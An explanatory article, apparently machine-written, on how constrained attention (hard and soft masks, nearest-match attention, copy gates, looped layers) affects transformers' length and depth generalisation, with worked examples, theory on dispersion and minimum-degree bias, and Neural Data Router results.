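# Constraining attention in neural networks: how restricted information flow shapes what a model computes and how far it generalises

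## What does it mean to constrain attention?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's state. Each layer updates these states. Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token's state to another's. In the standard design, all-to-all attention, each token can receive information from every token visible to it. The visible tokens are the whole input if the model receives it at once, or only the preceding tokens in a language model that writes from left to right. Constrained attention is any mechanism whose design limits which tokens can exchange information or sets the order in which they do so.

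Researchers restrict attention for two reasons. One is to reduce computation, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. The other is that unrestricted attention lets a model fit its training examples with rules that fail on longer or deeper problems, and a restriction may steer training away from those rules.

### Scores and weights

A layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the state of token $i$ by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. A query and a key together give a score for how well two tokens match, and the value is the content that then moves. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors:

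$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The middle step, the softmax function, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $o_i$ is the weighted average that token $i$ receives. If three tokens are visible and their scores are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

An exponential is never zero, so even a poor match keeps some weight. As a sequence grows, these small weights add up and reduce the weight on the right token, an effect known as dispersion. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats standard self-attention as a graph that links every token to every other. Setting a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax removes the link, because its weight becomes exactly zero.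 Cutting off the third token in the example leaves weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

### A grid of columns and layers

In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) picture a transformer as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Attention moves information sideways between columns. A small feedforward network then transforms each column separately and passes the result to the next row. Solving a problem with several steps is largely a matter of routing each piece of information to the column and layer where it is needed.

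The ListOps test (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) illustrates this with nested lists of digits under four operators: maximum, minimum, median, and the last digit of the sum. In [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]], the inner list has to come first, and its maximum is 9. The outer list, once sorted, is then 4, 5, 8, 9. Its median is the average of the two middle values, 6.5, which the version of the task that Csordás and colleagues use rounds down to 6.

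On the grid, the digits 8, 4 and 9 must reach the MAX column in an early layer, and the resulting 9 must reach the MED column in a later one. The outer 4, 8 and 5 have to wait unchanged in the meantime. If the outer step runs too soon, on 4, 8 and 5 alone, the answer comes out as 5. (In a left-to-right model the MAX column cannot see its own digits, which come after it, so the inner result would have to form further along, for instance at the closing bracket.)

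The example also shows how a wrong method can give the right answer. If the inner operator is ignored and all six digits are pooled, the median is again 6.5, which rounds down to the correct 6. If MAX is changed to MIN, the correct answer drops to 4, but pooling still gives 6. A rule like this, which fits the training data without carrying out the intended algorithm, is called a shortcut.

### Ways to restrict the flow

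The most direct way to constrain attention is a hard mask, a table that blocks some links between tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity. A designer can fix the mask for all inputs, for example as a window that lets each token see only a fixed number of preceding ones, or derive it from each input. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) studies a model in which two items may exchange information only if the input graph has an edge between them, so each layer moves information exactly one edge. For a graph of $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, this cuts the number of possible on-off attention patterns from the order of $2^{n^2}$ to $2^m$. Information may still get around a blocked link by passing through other tokens, but this takes more layers.

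A soft mask weakens links without closing them. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, add a term $\log \sigma(M_{ij})$ to each score, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a value is never positive, so the term can only lower a score. In the three-token example, setting $M = -2$ for the third token and leaving the other links at full strength reduces the third token's weight from 0.11 to about 0.01.

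Matches can also compete by distance. In nearest-match attention, a matching token reduces the weight of all matches farther away, which helps when the same symbol occurs many times and the relevant copy is the closest. A copy gate acts on the columns rather than the links. It is a learned switch that lets a token pass through a layer unchanged, as the outer 4, 8 and 5 need to do above. The Neural Data Router combines both mechanisms.

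Another family of designs keeps a state for every pair of items. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, explains the idea with a road map. To decide whether town $b$ can be reached from town $a$ by taking one road and then another, a model must find a middle town $k$ with a road from $a$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $b$. A single town's state does not hold both facts unless earlier layers have gathered them there, but a state for the pair $(a, b)$ can take them directly from the pairs $(a, k)$ and $(k, b)$. "Constraint" is a slightly odd word for this, because the model stores more than an ordinary transformer does, but information about a pair can arrive only through a shared third item. The design also needs a lot of computation. With 64 items there are 4,096 ordered pairs, if each item also pairs with itself, and the model must process 262,144 combinations of a pair with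 a third item at every step.

Sparse attention reads only a selected subset of the tokens. Some versions use a fixed pattern such as the window, while others score the tokens with a quick calculation and then run the full softmax over the highest-scoring few. The main motive is usually to save computation.

These designs differ in where the restriction comes from. A window is the same for every text. A mask taken from a graph changes with each input, although the rule for building it does not. The soft mask of Ma and colleagues is partly designed and partly learned. The researchers choose the initial pattern and training adjusts it, after which it is the same for all inputs. Gates, nearest-match weights and score-based selection depend on states the model has just computed, so they can differ from one layer to the next.

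Constraints also differ in how strictly they block links. A hard mask applies regardless of the data, so blocking a necessary link may make the task unsolvable. A soft mask only weakens a link, which training can restore. This makes it safer when the designer has misjudged which links are needed, but less reliable at enforcing a well-chosen constraint.

### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A problem with enough nested steps will run out of rows in the grid. A looped transformer applies the same layer or block repeatedly, so it can take more steps on harder inputs. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of such models, write the repeated part as

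$$h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r)$$

where $h_r$ stands for the token states after $r$ passes and $\theta$ for the shared weights. A block of $L$ layers that runs $R$ times has an effective depth of $RL$. Under strict sharing, all weights in the block stay the same from pass to pass; relaxed sharing adds some weights specific to each pass.

Looping doesn't limit which tokens can exchange information, but several constrained designs depend on it. Csordás and colleagues argue that a model can combine known operations in any order only if every operation is available at every step. Shared weights guarantee this, whereas a model that can compute a median only in layer 3 can't apply it to an inner result that arrives at layer 7. *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) likewise lists the likely requirements for ListOps as gating, the ability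 to work in any order, and a number of layers that adapts to the input.

Le and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Saunshi and colleagues tested the effect of sharing weights between layers. They compared a model that runs a 12-layer block twice with one that has 24 separate layers, after training both on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, averaging 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better).

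*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the task horizon, which is the number of steps an example requires, from the recurrent depth, which is the number of times the stack runs. Each loop through the stack updates all columns at once and need not match any single step of the problem. Still, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that more loops at test time allow a model to chain more facts than it did in training.

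### The test problems

Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks, where researchers know the correct procedure and can control how hard the problems are. Length generalisation means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Depth generalisation means answering correctly on problems with more nested or chained steps than any seen in training, which a long flat list does not test.

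Compositional table lookup is about as simple as a chained task can be. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, generated random tables that map each of the eight three-bit strings to its own three-bit output. If table *g* turns 001 into 110 and table *c* turns 110 into 111, then *g* followed by *c* turns 001 into 111. The learner has to memorise the tables, but it doesn't have to memorise anything more to apply them in a new chain. In Csordás and colleagues' version, an input such as "101 d a b" means apply *d* to 101, then *a*, then *b*. Their models train on chains of one to five tables and are tested on chains of nine or ten.

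Nested arithmetic adds branching. The expression ((4\*7)+2) equals 30, and only the last digit counts, so the answer is 0. For this task and for ListOps, the same researchers train on up to five levels of nesting and test on seven and eight. Both training and test problems have at most 50 tokens, so the test isolates depth fairly well. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea train on ListOps sequences with up to 100 tokens, six levels and five arguments per list. They then test on deeper problems, on sequences of up to 1,000 tokens, and on lists with 10 or 15 arguments. These tests don't fully separate length from depth, because the longer sequences may also nest up to 20 levels deep.

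In graph reachability, the model must decide whether a path leads from one node to another. If one-way roads run from A to B, B to C and D to A, then C is reachable from A in two hops, but D is not reachable from A. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained a looped model on problems of one to five hops, under a mask that lets information cross one edge per step. The model was right on every test up to eight hops, as long as it ran at least one step per hop. With one step fewer than that, it did no better than guessing, because the information had not yet arrived. At ten hops, its accuracy fell to chance.

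*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a broader benchmark, CLRS-30, which covers thirty algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, searching, shortest paths and string matching. Models train on inputs of 16 items and are tested on inputs of 64. For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the required output is a pointer from each item to its predecessor in the sorted list, so 5 points to 4, 4 to 3, and so on down to 1, which points to itself. The data also include hints, which record the algorithm's intermediate states, such as the list after each insertion. In 2022 the best baseline averaged about 51% on the larger inputs. By November 2026 Mohsenvand had reached 97 to 98% with pair states and no hints.

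### What a network can represent and what training finds

For many tasks of this kind, someone can write down weights that make a transformer solve the task, but training may never find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of transformer ability with experiments and found that predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that a task is easy. Predictions that a task is easy tend to rest on such hand-written weights.

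The usual illustration is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. Transformers can represent parity, but they fail to learn it in practice. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trace the failure to the fact that flipping any single bit changes the answer. They prove that functions this sensitive occupy a vanishingly small region of the space of possible weights, which random starting weights almost surely miss. The theorem covers only random weights, but they observed in experiments that the preference for less sensitive functions persists through training.

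Such a preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Mijangos and colleagues define it more strictly as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training data and a new input, logically entails the learner's prediction. A two-bit example shows why every learner needs one. Suppose the training data say that 00 is even and that 01 and 10 are odd. Parity and the rule "odd if there is any 1" both fit these cases, but they disagree about 11, and the data don't determine which rule is right. Ma and colleagues tested ordinary transformers on a parity task with withheld cases like this, and found that they answered every training case correctly and every withheld case wrongly.

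In an early experiment on table lookup, Liška and colleagues showed that a recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, could answer 96% of all single and chained lookups correctly when its internal states were directly supervised. They then trained 50,000 such networks on inputs and outputs alone. Nearly all of them mastered the training cases, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld cases right. Seemingly minor accidents, such as the order in which the tasks came up, distinguished these networks from the rest, rather than their starting weights. Three years later, the Neural Data Router, with shared layers, a copy gate and nearest-match attention, answered perfectly on chains up to twice as long as any it had trained on.

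## Why does all-to-all attention often miss the algorithm?

At least four causes keep a transformer with all-to-all attention from learning procedures it could in principle carry out. They often act together, but any one can be enough to produce wrong answers.

### Dispersion

Suppose that one of $n$ visible tokens is the right one, that its score exceeds the others by a margin $\Delta$, and that the others all tie. Let the softmax have a temperature $T$, a number that divides every score beforehand, so that a lower temperature gives sharper weights. (The standard formula has $T = 1$.) Measured from the common score of the others, the right token adds $e^{\Delta/T}$ to the softmax sum and each of the others adds 1. The right token's weight is therefore

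$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta/T}}{e^{\Delta/T} + (n-1)} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With $\Delta/T = 5$, the right token's weight is about 0.91 when $n = 16$ and about 0.035 when $n = 4{,}096$. In the longer sequence, the right token still receives 148 times the weight of any other token, but the other 4,095 together receive more than 96% of the total, so the average consists almost entirely of irrelevant values.

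For the right token to keep half of the weight, the margin divided by the temperature, $\Delta/T$, must be at least $\log(n-1)$. Any other fixed share only adds a constant to this bound. To keep 90%, for example, the ratio must be 4.9 at 16 tokens and 10.5 at 4,096. The ratio therefore has to grow like $\log n$, and nothing in the standard formula makes it do so.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that training cannot remove the problem. If the scores are bounded, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores because each layer is a continuous function that maps bounded inputs to bounded outputs.

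How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. When the researchers ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads. At that spread, no token can receive more than about 7% of a head's attention weight. But the widest spread was 14.8, which can put over 99% of the weight on a single token, so some heads could still focus on one token in much longer inputs.

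They also trained a network with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, the largest size in training, but fell to 81.3% on 256 items, 22.6% on 4,096 and 12.4% on 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention weights were too spread out raised accuracy on 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

One reason for the small gain is that the right item doesn't always have the highest score. Mohsenvand separates errors in the scores from errors in the softmax. In one test, based on the card game SET, a layer must find two cards on the table that complete a set with a third card. Mohsenvand set the weights by hand, so that only the softmax could go wrong. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards, the layer made mistakes from 48 cards on. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, it was right on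 every deal up to 364 cards. He also trained softmax networks to find the largest item, and their learned scores had small errors, a few thousandths of the full range. These errors are harmless among 16 items but decide the result among thousands. Lowering the temperature can't correct them, even in the limit of zero, where only the top score counts.

The $\log n$ rule also assumes that all the competitors trail by the same margin. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) replaces this single margin with $N(t)$, the number of tokens whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest. The critical sharpness, $1/T$, is then the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$ over all $t$. The leading tokens get similar weights when the sharpness is far below this value, and one token gets nearly all the weight when it is far above. If all competitors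 trail by $\Delta$, the formula gives $\log n / \Delta$, matching the derivation above. If the scores look like random draws from a bell curve, few tokens score close to the highest, and *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a critical sharpness that grows more slowly, as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

Real models follow neither rule closely. Hayase and Karakida tested Alibaba's language model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens. It predicted text best when the sharpness grew roughly as $(\log n)^p$, with an exponent $p$ of 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own sharpness for each length, the exponent was 0.4 to 0.5. A correction that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

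Another option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses entmax, a function that gives exactly zero weight to tokens whose scores are far enough below the highest. The required gap doesn't depend on the number of tokens, $n$. When entmax's parameter $\alpha$ is 1.5, the correct token gets all the weight if it scores at least 2 higher than every other token.

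### A preference for simple fits

The ordinary transformers in Ma and colleagues' parity experiment got every withheld case wrong because of the rule they had learned. Dispersion can't explain these errors, since the withheld inputs were no longer than the ones in training.

The algebra is easiest if +1 stands for a 0 bit and −1 for a 1 bit, and likewise +1 for an even count of 1s and −1 for an odd one. Parity of two bits is then simply the product $x_1 x_2$. But a sum fits three of the four cases equally well:

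| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True answer, $x_1 x_2$ | Simpler fit, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (withheld) | +1 | −3 |

On the withheld case the sum gives −3, and its negative sign means "odd", but the correct answer is even. The sum has degree one because no term multiplies two inputs together, while the product has degree two. Every function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The minimum-degree interpolator is the function that fits all the training cases with the lowest-degree terms, and the transformers' answers on parity match it exactly.

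The same preference can harm length generalisation. Suppose the training strings have at most three bits and are padded with zeros to a fixed length. Then $x_4$ is +1 in every training string, and $x_1 x_2 x_3$ fits the data as well as $x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4$. The lower-degree rule ignores the fourth bit, so it gives the wrong answer whenever that bit is a 1.

Existing theory only partly explains why training should prefer low-degree functions. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, proves that transformers generalise well on functions with a few low-degree terms, but the proof assumes an idealised learner that picks solutions whose error changes little when the weights shift slightly. The paper also suggests why writing out intermediate steps helps. The parity of four bits has degree four, but a model that writes down each running result multiplies only two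 numbers at each step.

For long enough inputs, the result of Kövér and colleagues on sensitive functions covers parity and every other function for which each input has at least one bit whose flip changes the answer. Outputting the first bit of a string is such a function, so their theory predicts that transformers will effectively fail to learn even this simple task.

The preference can be weak. On the task of finding the majority among three bits, Ma and colleagues' ordinary transformers got about 60% of the withheld cases right, with large differences between runs. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that the preference weakens when inputs can take more than two values. A designer's mask can also override it. It is still unclear what else influences transformers, but one candidate is how close a new case is to the training examples. Minimum degree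 therefore accounts well for small logical tasks, but how well it applies to language is uncertain.

### Positions outside the training range

Apart from the mask that hides later tokens, attention ignores order unless the model receives information about position. One method adds a learned vector for each absolute position. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 is never used in training, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its random starting value. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that accuracy with this method is close to chance beyond the training range.

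With absolute positions, a model has to learn a rule such as "look three tokens back" separately for each position. Learning that position 10 attends to position 7, and 11 to 8, teaches it nothing about position 51. A relative encoding makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens, so one learned preference for distance 3 applies at every position. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many language models use, does this by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on its position. Only the difference between the two angles affects the score.

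Relative encodings don't guarantee length generalisation, because longer inputs also contain longer distances between tokens. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) explains that attention scores can grow very large at distances that never occurred in training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) states that RoPE in its usual form may even impair length generalisation.

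Varying the position numbers during training is a remedy that takes fairly little compute. In positional skip-wise training, or PoSE, a sequence of 50 tokens might carry the numbers 1 to 20 and then 300 to 329. This trains the model on high positions and long distances without processing long texts. Such renumbering often works, which is good evidence that untrained positions are a cause in their own right. It does not reduce dispersion, because the number of competing tokens in training stays the same.

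### Too few layers for the depth of the problem

A 12-layer transformer performs only 12 rounds of attention for each token it writes. If each round follows one link of a chain, the transformer cannot follow a chain of 13 links, just as the looped graph model could not follow paths when it ran one step too few.

Some problems allow faster progress. In route-finding, for example, a model can join two four-road routes it has already found into a route of eight, and so double its reach in every round. Mohsenvand points out that a looped layer with states for pairs of items can cover $2^L$ steps in $L$ loops this way, if it learns to do so in training. His design has no such shortcut for depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph to its end before trying the next, so the number of loops has to grow with the input.

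A model with too few layers may still do well in training by learning a shortcut, as transformers trained on graph connectivity sometimes do. Alternatively, it can write intermediate results into its own output, in a scratchpad or chain of thought, so that each new token gives it another pass through all the layers. But this uses a longer sequence in place of more layers, which brings back the problems of dispersion and unfamiliar positions.

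### When length generalisation is possible

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a model that does well on short inputs must also do well on long ones. The main condition is that each output depends on a small, fixed number $k$ of earlier tokens that lie within a bounded distance of one another.

They model the data as mostly noise. Nearly all tokens come at random from a background distribution. Among them sit $k$ informative tokens, and the right output is a function of these alone. An idealised form of attention then scores whole sets of $k$ tokens at a time:

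$$h(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{e^{g_0(S,\,x_S)}}{\sum_{S'} e^{g_0(S',\,x_{S'})}}\; g_1(x_S)$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of $k$ positions, and $x_S$ denotes the tokens at those positions. The function $g_0$ scores a set, and $g_1$ computes an output from it. With $k = 1$, this is an ordinary attention head. A larger $k$ represents several layers, which can gather information about several tokens in one state.

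The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Some function in the model class has an error of at most $\delta$ at every length.
- A set of tokens gets a score of minus infinity if it stretches over more than $L_{\text{local}}$ positions.
- Moving a set along the sequence doesn't change its score.
- The informative tokens turn up in similar arrangements at short and long lengths. A factor $\eta$ limits how much the probabilities of these arrangements may differ.

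The theorem also assumes an idealised learner that finds the function with the lowest expected error on lengths from $L/2$ to $L$, so it doesn't cover gradient descent or limited data. If $L$ is at least four times $L_{\text{local}}$, and the longer length $\bar{L}$ exceeds $L$ by a multiple of $L_{\text{local}}$, the error at $\bar{L}$ is at most $\eta_L\,\eta_{\bar{L}}\,L\,\bar{L}^2\,\delta$.

In outline, this holds because a long input contains no new kind of local window. Only tokens within a short window can form a set that counts, and the set's score does not depend on where the window lies. A background window that causes an error in a long input can therefore also occur in a short one, where it would already have raised the training error. The factors in front of $\delta$ arise because the longer input has more windows and the arrangements have somewhat different probabilities.

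Those factors are large. If the informative group is equally likely to start anywhere, $\eta$ can equal the length, and going from 100 tokens to 1,000 multiplies $\delta$ by $10^{13}$. Golowich and colleagues did not try to tighten the bound, which is most meaningful when $\delta$ is zero. A more important limitation is that the idealised attention may give irrelevant sets a score of exactly minus infinity, and in typical cases the correct function uses such scores to single out the right set. An ordinary softmax can't do this without a mask, so the theorem largely assumes that dispersion doesn't occur.

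Locality is also a strong condition. To reverse a string, a model has to connect the first input letter with the last output letter, and the distance between them grows with the string's length. Position coupling removes this distance by giving related tokens the same position number. For a string of four letters, the input is numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, the separator 0, and the output 4, 3, 2, 1, so each letter and its copy are at distance zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this method removes the need for locality. They also show that, without such a change, length generalisation can fail if any one of their main assumptions is missing.

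### Tests on parity, variables and language

Golowich and colleagues first tested sparsity with a variant of parity. Each bit follows a marker, and the model must give the parity of the $k$ bits that special markers select. The training sequences had 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained with up to eight selected bits were almost perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens. Accuracy dropped quickly when there were more selected bits than in training, even at the training lengths. Models trained with up to 10 or 12 selected bits did well at the training lengths but generalised worse to long sequences as $k$ rose. Parity is therefore learnable when few bits matter and training doesn't withhold a particular combination of them, as it did in the two-bit example.

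The next test kept the full parity task but let the model write running results in a scratchpad. When the model wrote a result after every input bit, each result depended on two tokens, the previous result and the new bit. When it wrote a result after every fourth bit, each result depended on five tokens. All versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but the version that wrote results most often generalised best. This is fairly strong evidence for the role of sparsity, because that version also had the longest output and so the most chances to make a mistake.

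One approach to chains of variable assignments (follow $a$ to $b$, then $b$ to $c$) combines a scratchpad with a form of position coupling in which the model predicts the position numbers itself. Models trained this way generalised to about three times the training length, for chains of two to five steps. Removing either the coupling or the scratchpad made the results much worse.

Their language experiment is more tentative. They trained a model on 64-token passages of web text, using PoSE in the last 30% of training, and tested it on 128 tokens. Its perplexity fell from 17.59 with 64 tokens of context to 14.74 with 128, close to the 14.49 of a model trained on 128. Hiding all but five of the earliest 64 tokens for each prediction preserved nearly all the benefit of the longer context. But they chose the five by measuring which tokens most helped to predict the actual next word, which favours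 the sparse version. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that five tokens would be enough for documents much longer than 128 tokens, or that a model could find those five without knowing the next word.

### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, transformers generalise to all lengths once the training inputs exceed some finite length, but they didn't say what that length was. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) give the first estimates in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They ask how large $N$ must be for two transformers that agree on all inputs up to length $N$ to also roughly agree on longer ones. If one is the correct solution and the other is the trained model, the trained model generalises.

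The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect inside both models. In a one-layer model with limited numerical precision, it is enough to preserve the proportions of the different tokens that receive attention. The required length is then on the order of

$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\; \frac{C^2\,\Delta_p^7\,|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between a top score and a lower one, $C$ a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta_p$ the period with which position vectors repeat, $|\Sigma|$ the vocabulary size, $\tau$ the range of local position effects and $\varepsilon$ the error one is willing to accept. In the second term, halving the acceptable error quadruples the length. The first term can be far worse. With eight bits it is 256 for a gap of 1 and 65,536 for a gap of 0.5.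 This model also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which is the correction that dispersion calls for and which a standard transformer lacks.

In experiments with one- and two-layer transformers, Izzo and colleagues found that the error levelled off as test inputs grew. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer inputs and at a higher value for harder tasks, such as averaging tokens that recur with a longer period. Both trends are in the direction the formula predicts, but the experiments don't confirm its exact powers.

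*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no general formula of this kind exists. To choose between two rules, a learner has to see an input on which they differ. For transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention, no algorithm can compute an upper limit on the length of the shortest such input, even with only two layers. The proof turns each polynomial equation into a transformer that accepts some input exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can decide in general. The bounds of Izzo and colleagues still hold because their two-layer model has to respond smoothly to small changes.

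If the transformer also rounds inside attention, there is a limit, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a rule that accepts strings with at least $2^{20}$ copies of the letter *a* takes only about 20 bits to state, but it differs from a rule that rejects everything only on strings of more than a million letters. These are worst cases for a learner that must be exactly right at every length, and most useful tasks may be much easier.

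In practice, the length of the training inputs can matter more than the size of the model. Yang and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit additions and all failed on 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit additions, however, made 60-digit ones possible. Position coupling has since let models add numbers many times longer than those they trained on. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* adds the number of examples to the theory and concludes that a few long strings can help more than many short ones.

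## What happens when each token attends to its nearest match?

Csordás and colleagues designed the Neural Data Router so that a transformer could carry out the steps of a problem in the right order, even when the problem is deeper than those it was trained on. It combines shared layers, a copy gate and nearest-match attention. It has at least as many layers as the problem's longest chain of dependent steps.

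### The copy gate

A standard transformer layer has residual connections, which add the output of each block to its input. A column that has to wait stays unchanged only if every block adds exactly zero to it, which is hard to learn when the same weights must also transform other columns. The copy gate gives the layer a direct way to leave a column alone. Let $h_i$ be the state of column $i$ before the layer and $a_i$ its state after the attention step. The layer then computes

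$$u_i = \text{LayerNorm}(F_{\text{data}}(a_i)), \qquad g_i = \sigma(F_{\text{gate}}(a_i)), \qquad h_i' = g_i \odot u_i + (1 - g_i) \odot h_i$$

$F_{\text{data}}$ and $F_{\text{gate}}$ are small feedforward networks, LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where the gate $g_i$ is 0, the old state is kept, and where it is 1, the new value $u_i$ replaces it. Gate values in between mix the two, so an old value of 2, a new value of 6 and a gate of 0.25 give $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$.

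The gate depends on $a_i$, which contains information from other columns, so a column can wait until its inputs are ready. In [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]], the gate of the MED column can stay closed until the 9 appears in the MAX column. In preliminary tests, gates that could not skip a whole layer or did not depend on the other columns performed no better than a regular transformer.

Before training, the researchers set the gate network's bias, a constant added to its output, to −3. Since $\sigma(-3)$ is about 0.047, each layer at first replaces only about 5% of a column's state, and roughly half of the original state survives 14 layers. This helps the training signal reach the early layers. It also makes copying the default, so the network has to learn when to open a gate.

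### Nearest-match attention

Softmax makes all visible tokens compete for weight at once. Nearest-match attention first turns each score into a separate match probability, $P_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij})$, and then lets nearer matches reduce the weight of those farther away:

$$A_{ij} = P_{ij} \prod_{k \text{ nearer to } i \text{ than } j} (1 - P_{ik})$$

Attention can be pictured as a search that starts at token $i$ and moves outwards. At each token it reaches, the search stops with that token's match probability, and $A_{ij}$ is the probability that it stops at $j$. If the match probabilities from near to far are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, which add up to 0.991. The weights of all tokens farther away can total at most 0.009, and the first three weights stay the same however many of those tokens match.

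A softmax over the same scores would give the two good matches attention weights of about 0.50 each. With another hundred equally good matches, each weight would fall below 0.01.

Nearest-match attention gives no such protection against tokens between $i$ and the right match, each of which takes a small share of the weight even if it hardly matches. If a thousand such tokens each have a match probability of 0.001, the right token keeps only 37% of the weight it would otherwise have. When scores are bounded, match probabilities can't fall below some minimum, so the weight on a distant token eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens in between. This is faster than the $1/n$ decline of softmax, though it may start much later. If scores can go as low as −10, for instance, the right token can still keep half its weight with about 15,000 irrelevant tokens in between.

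The router attends in both directions, and when two tokens are equally far away, the one on the right counts as nearer. A token gives no weight to itself. The researchers also add a learned term to each score that depends on whether the other token is to the left or right, and they found this term crucial. Both directions occur even in short inputs, so a direction, unlike a position number, can't fall outside the training range.

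### Results on chains, arithmetic and nested lists

Csordás and colleagues tested models on table lookup problems written in two orders. The same problem might read "101 d a b" forward and "b a d 101" backward, with the same answer. The models were trained on 53,704 examples. There are eight possible outputs, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The comparison included LSTMs, recurrent networks with a gated memory. A bidirectional LSTM combines one pass from the left with one from the right. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs on the test problems, which have chains of nine or ten tables or seven or eight levels of nesting.

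| Model | Lookup, forward | Lookup, backward | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 22 | 74 | 71 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100 | 100 | 82 | 57 |
| Plain transformer | 13 | 12 | 47 | 74 |
| Relative positions | 23 | 13 | 77 | 79 |
| Relative positions + copy gate | 99 | 19 | – | – |
| Absolute or relative positions + copy gate | 98 | 98 | 80 | 90 |
| Nearest-match attention alone | 16 | 15 | – | – |
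| Nearest-match attention + copy gate (the router) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |

The LSTM does well when the symbols arrive in the order it has to process them. A bidirectional LSTM reads the input in both directions, so one of its passes fits table lookup in either order, but neither pass fits nested problems, where the computation starts somewhere in the middle.

The copy gate with relative positions solves only the forward order. The model reads its answer from the last column. In forward order, the last table to apply is always right beside that column. In backward order, it is near the front of the input, so its distance from that column grows as the chain gets longer. The researchers found that the model relied on this distance. When they read the answer from the first column instead, the results nearly swapped, to 17% forward and 100% backward.

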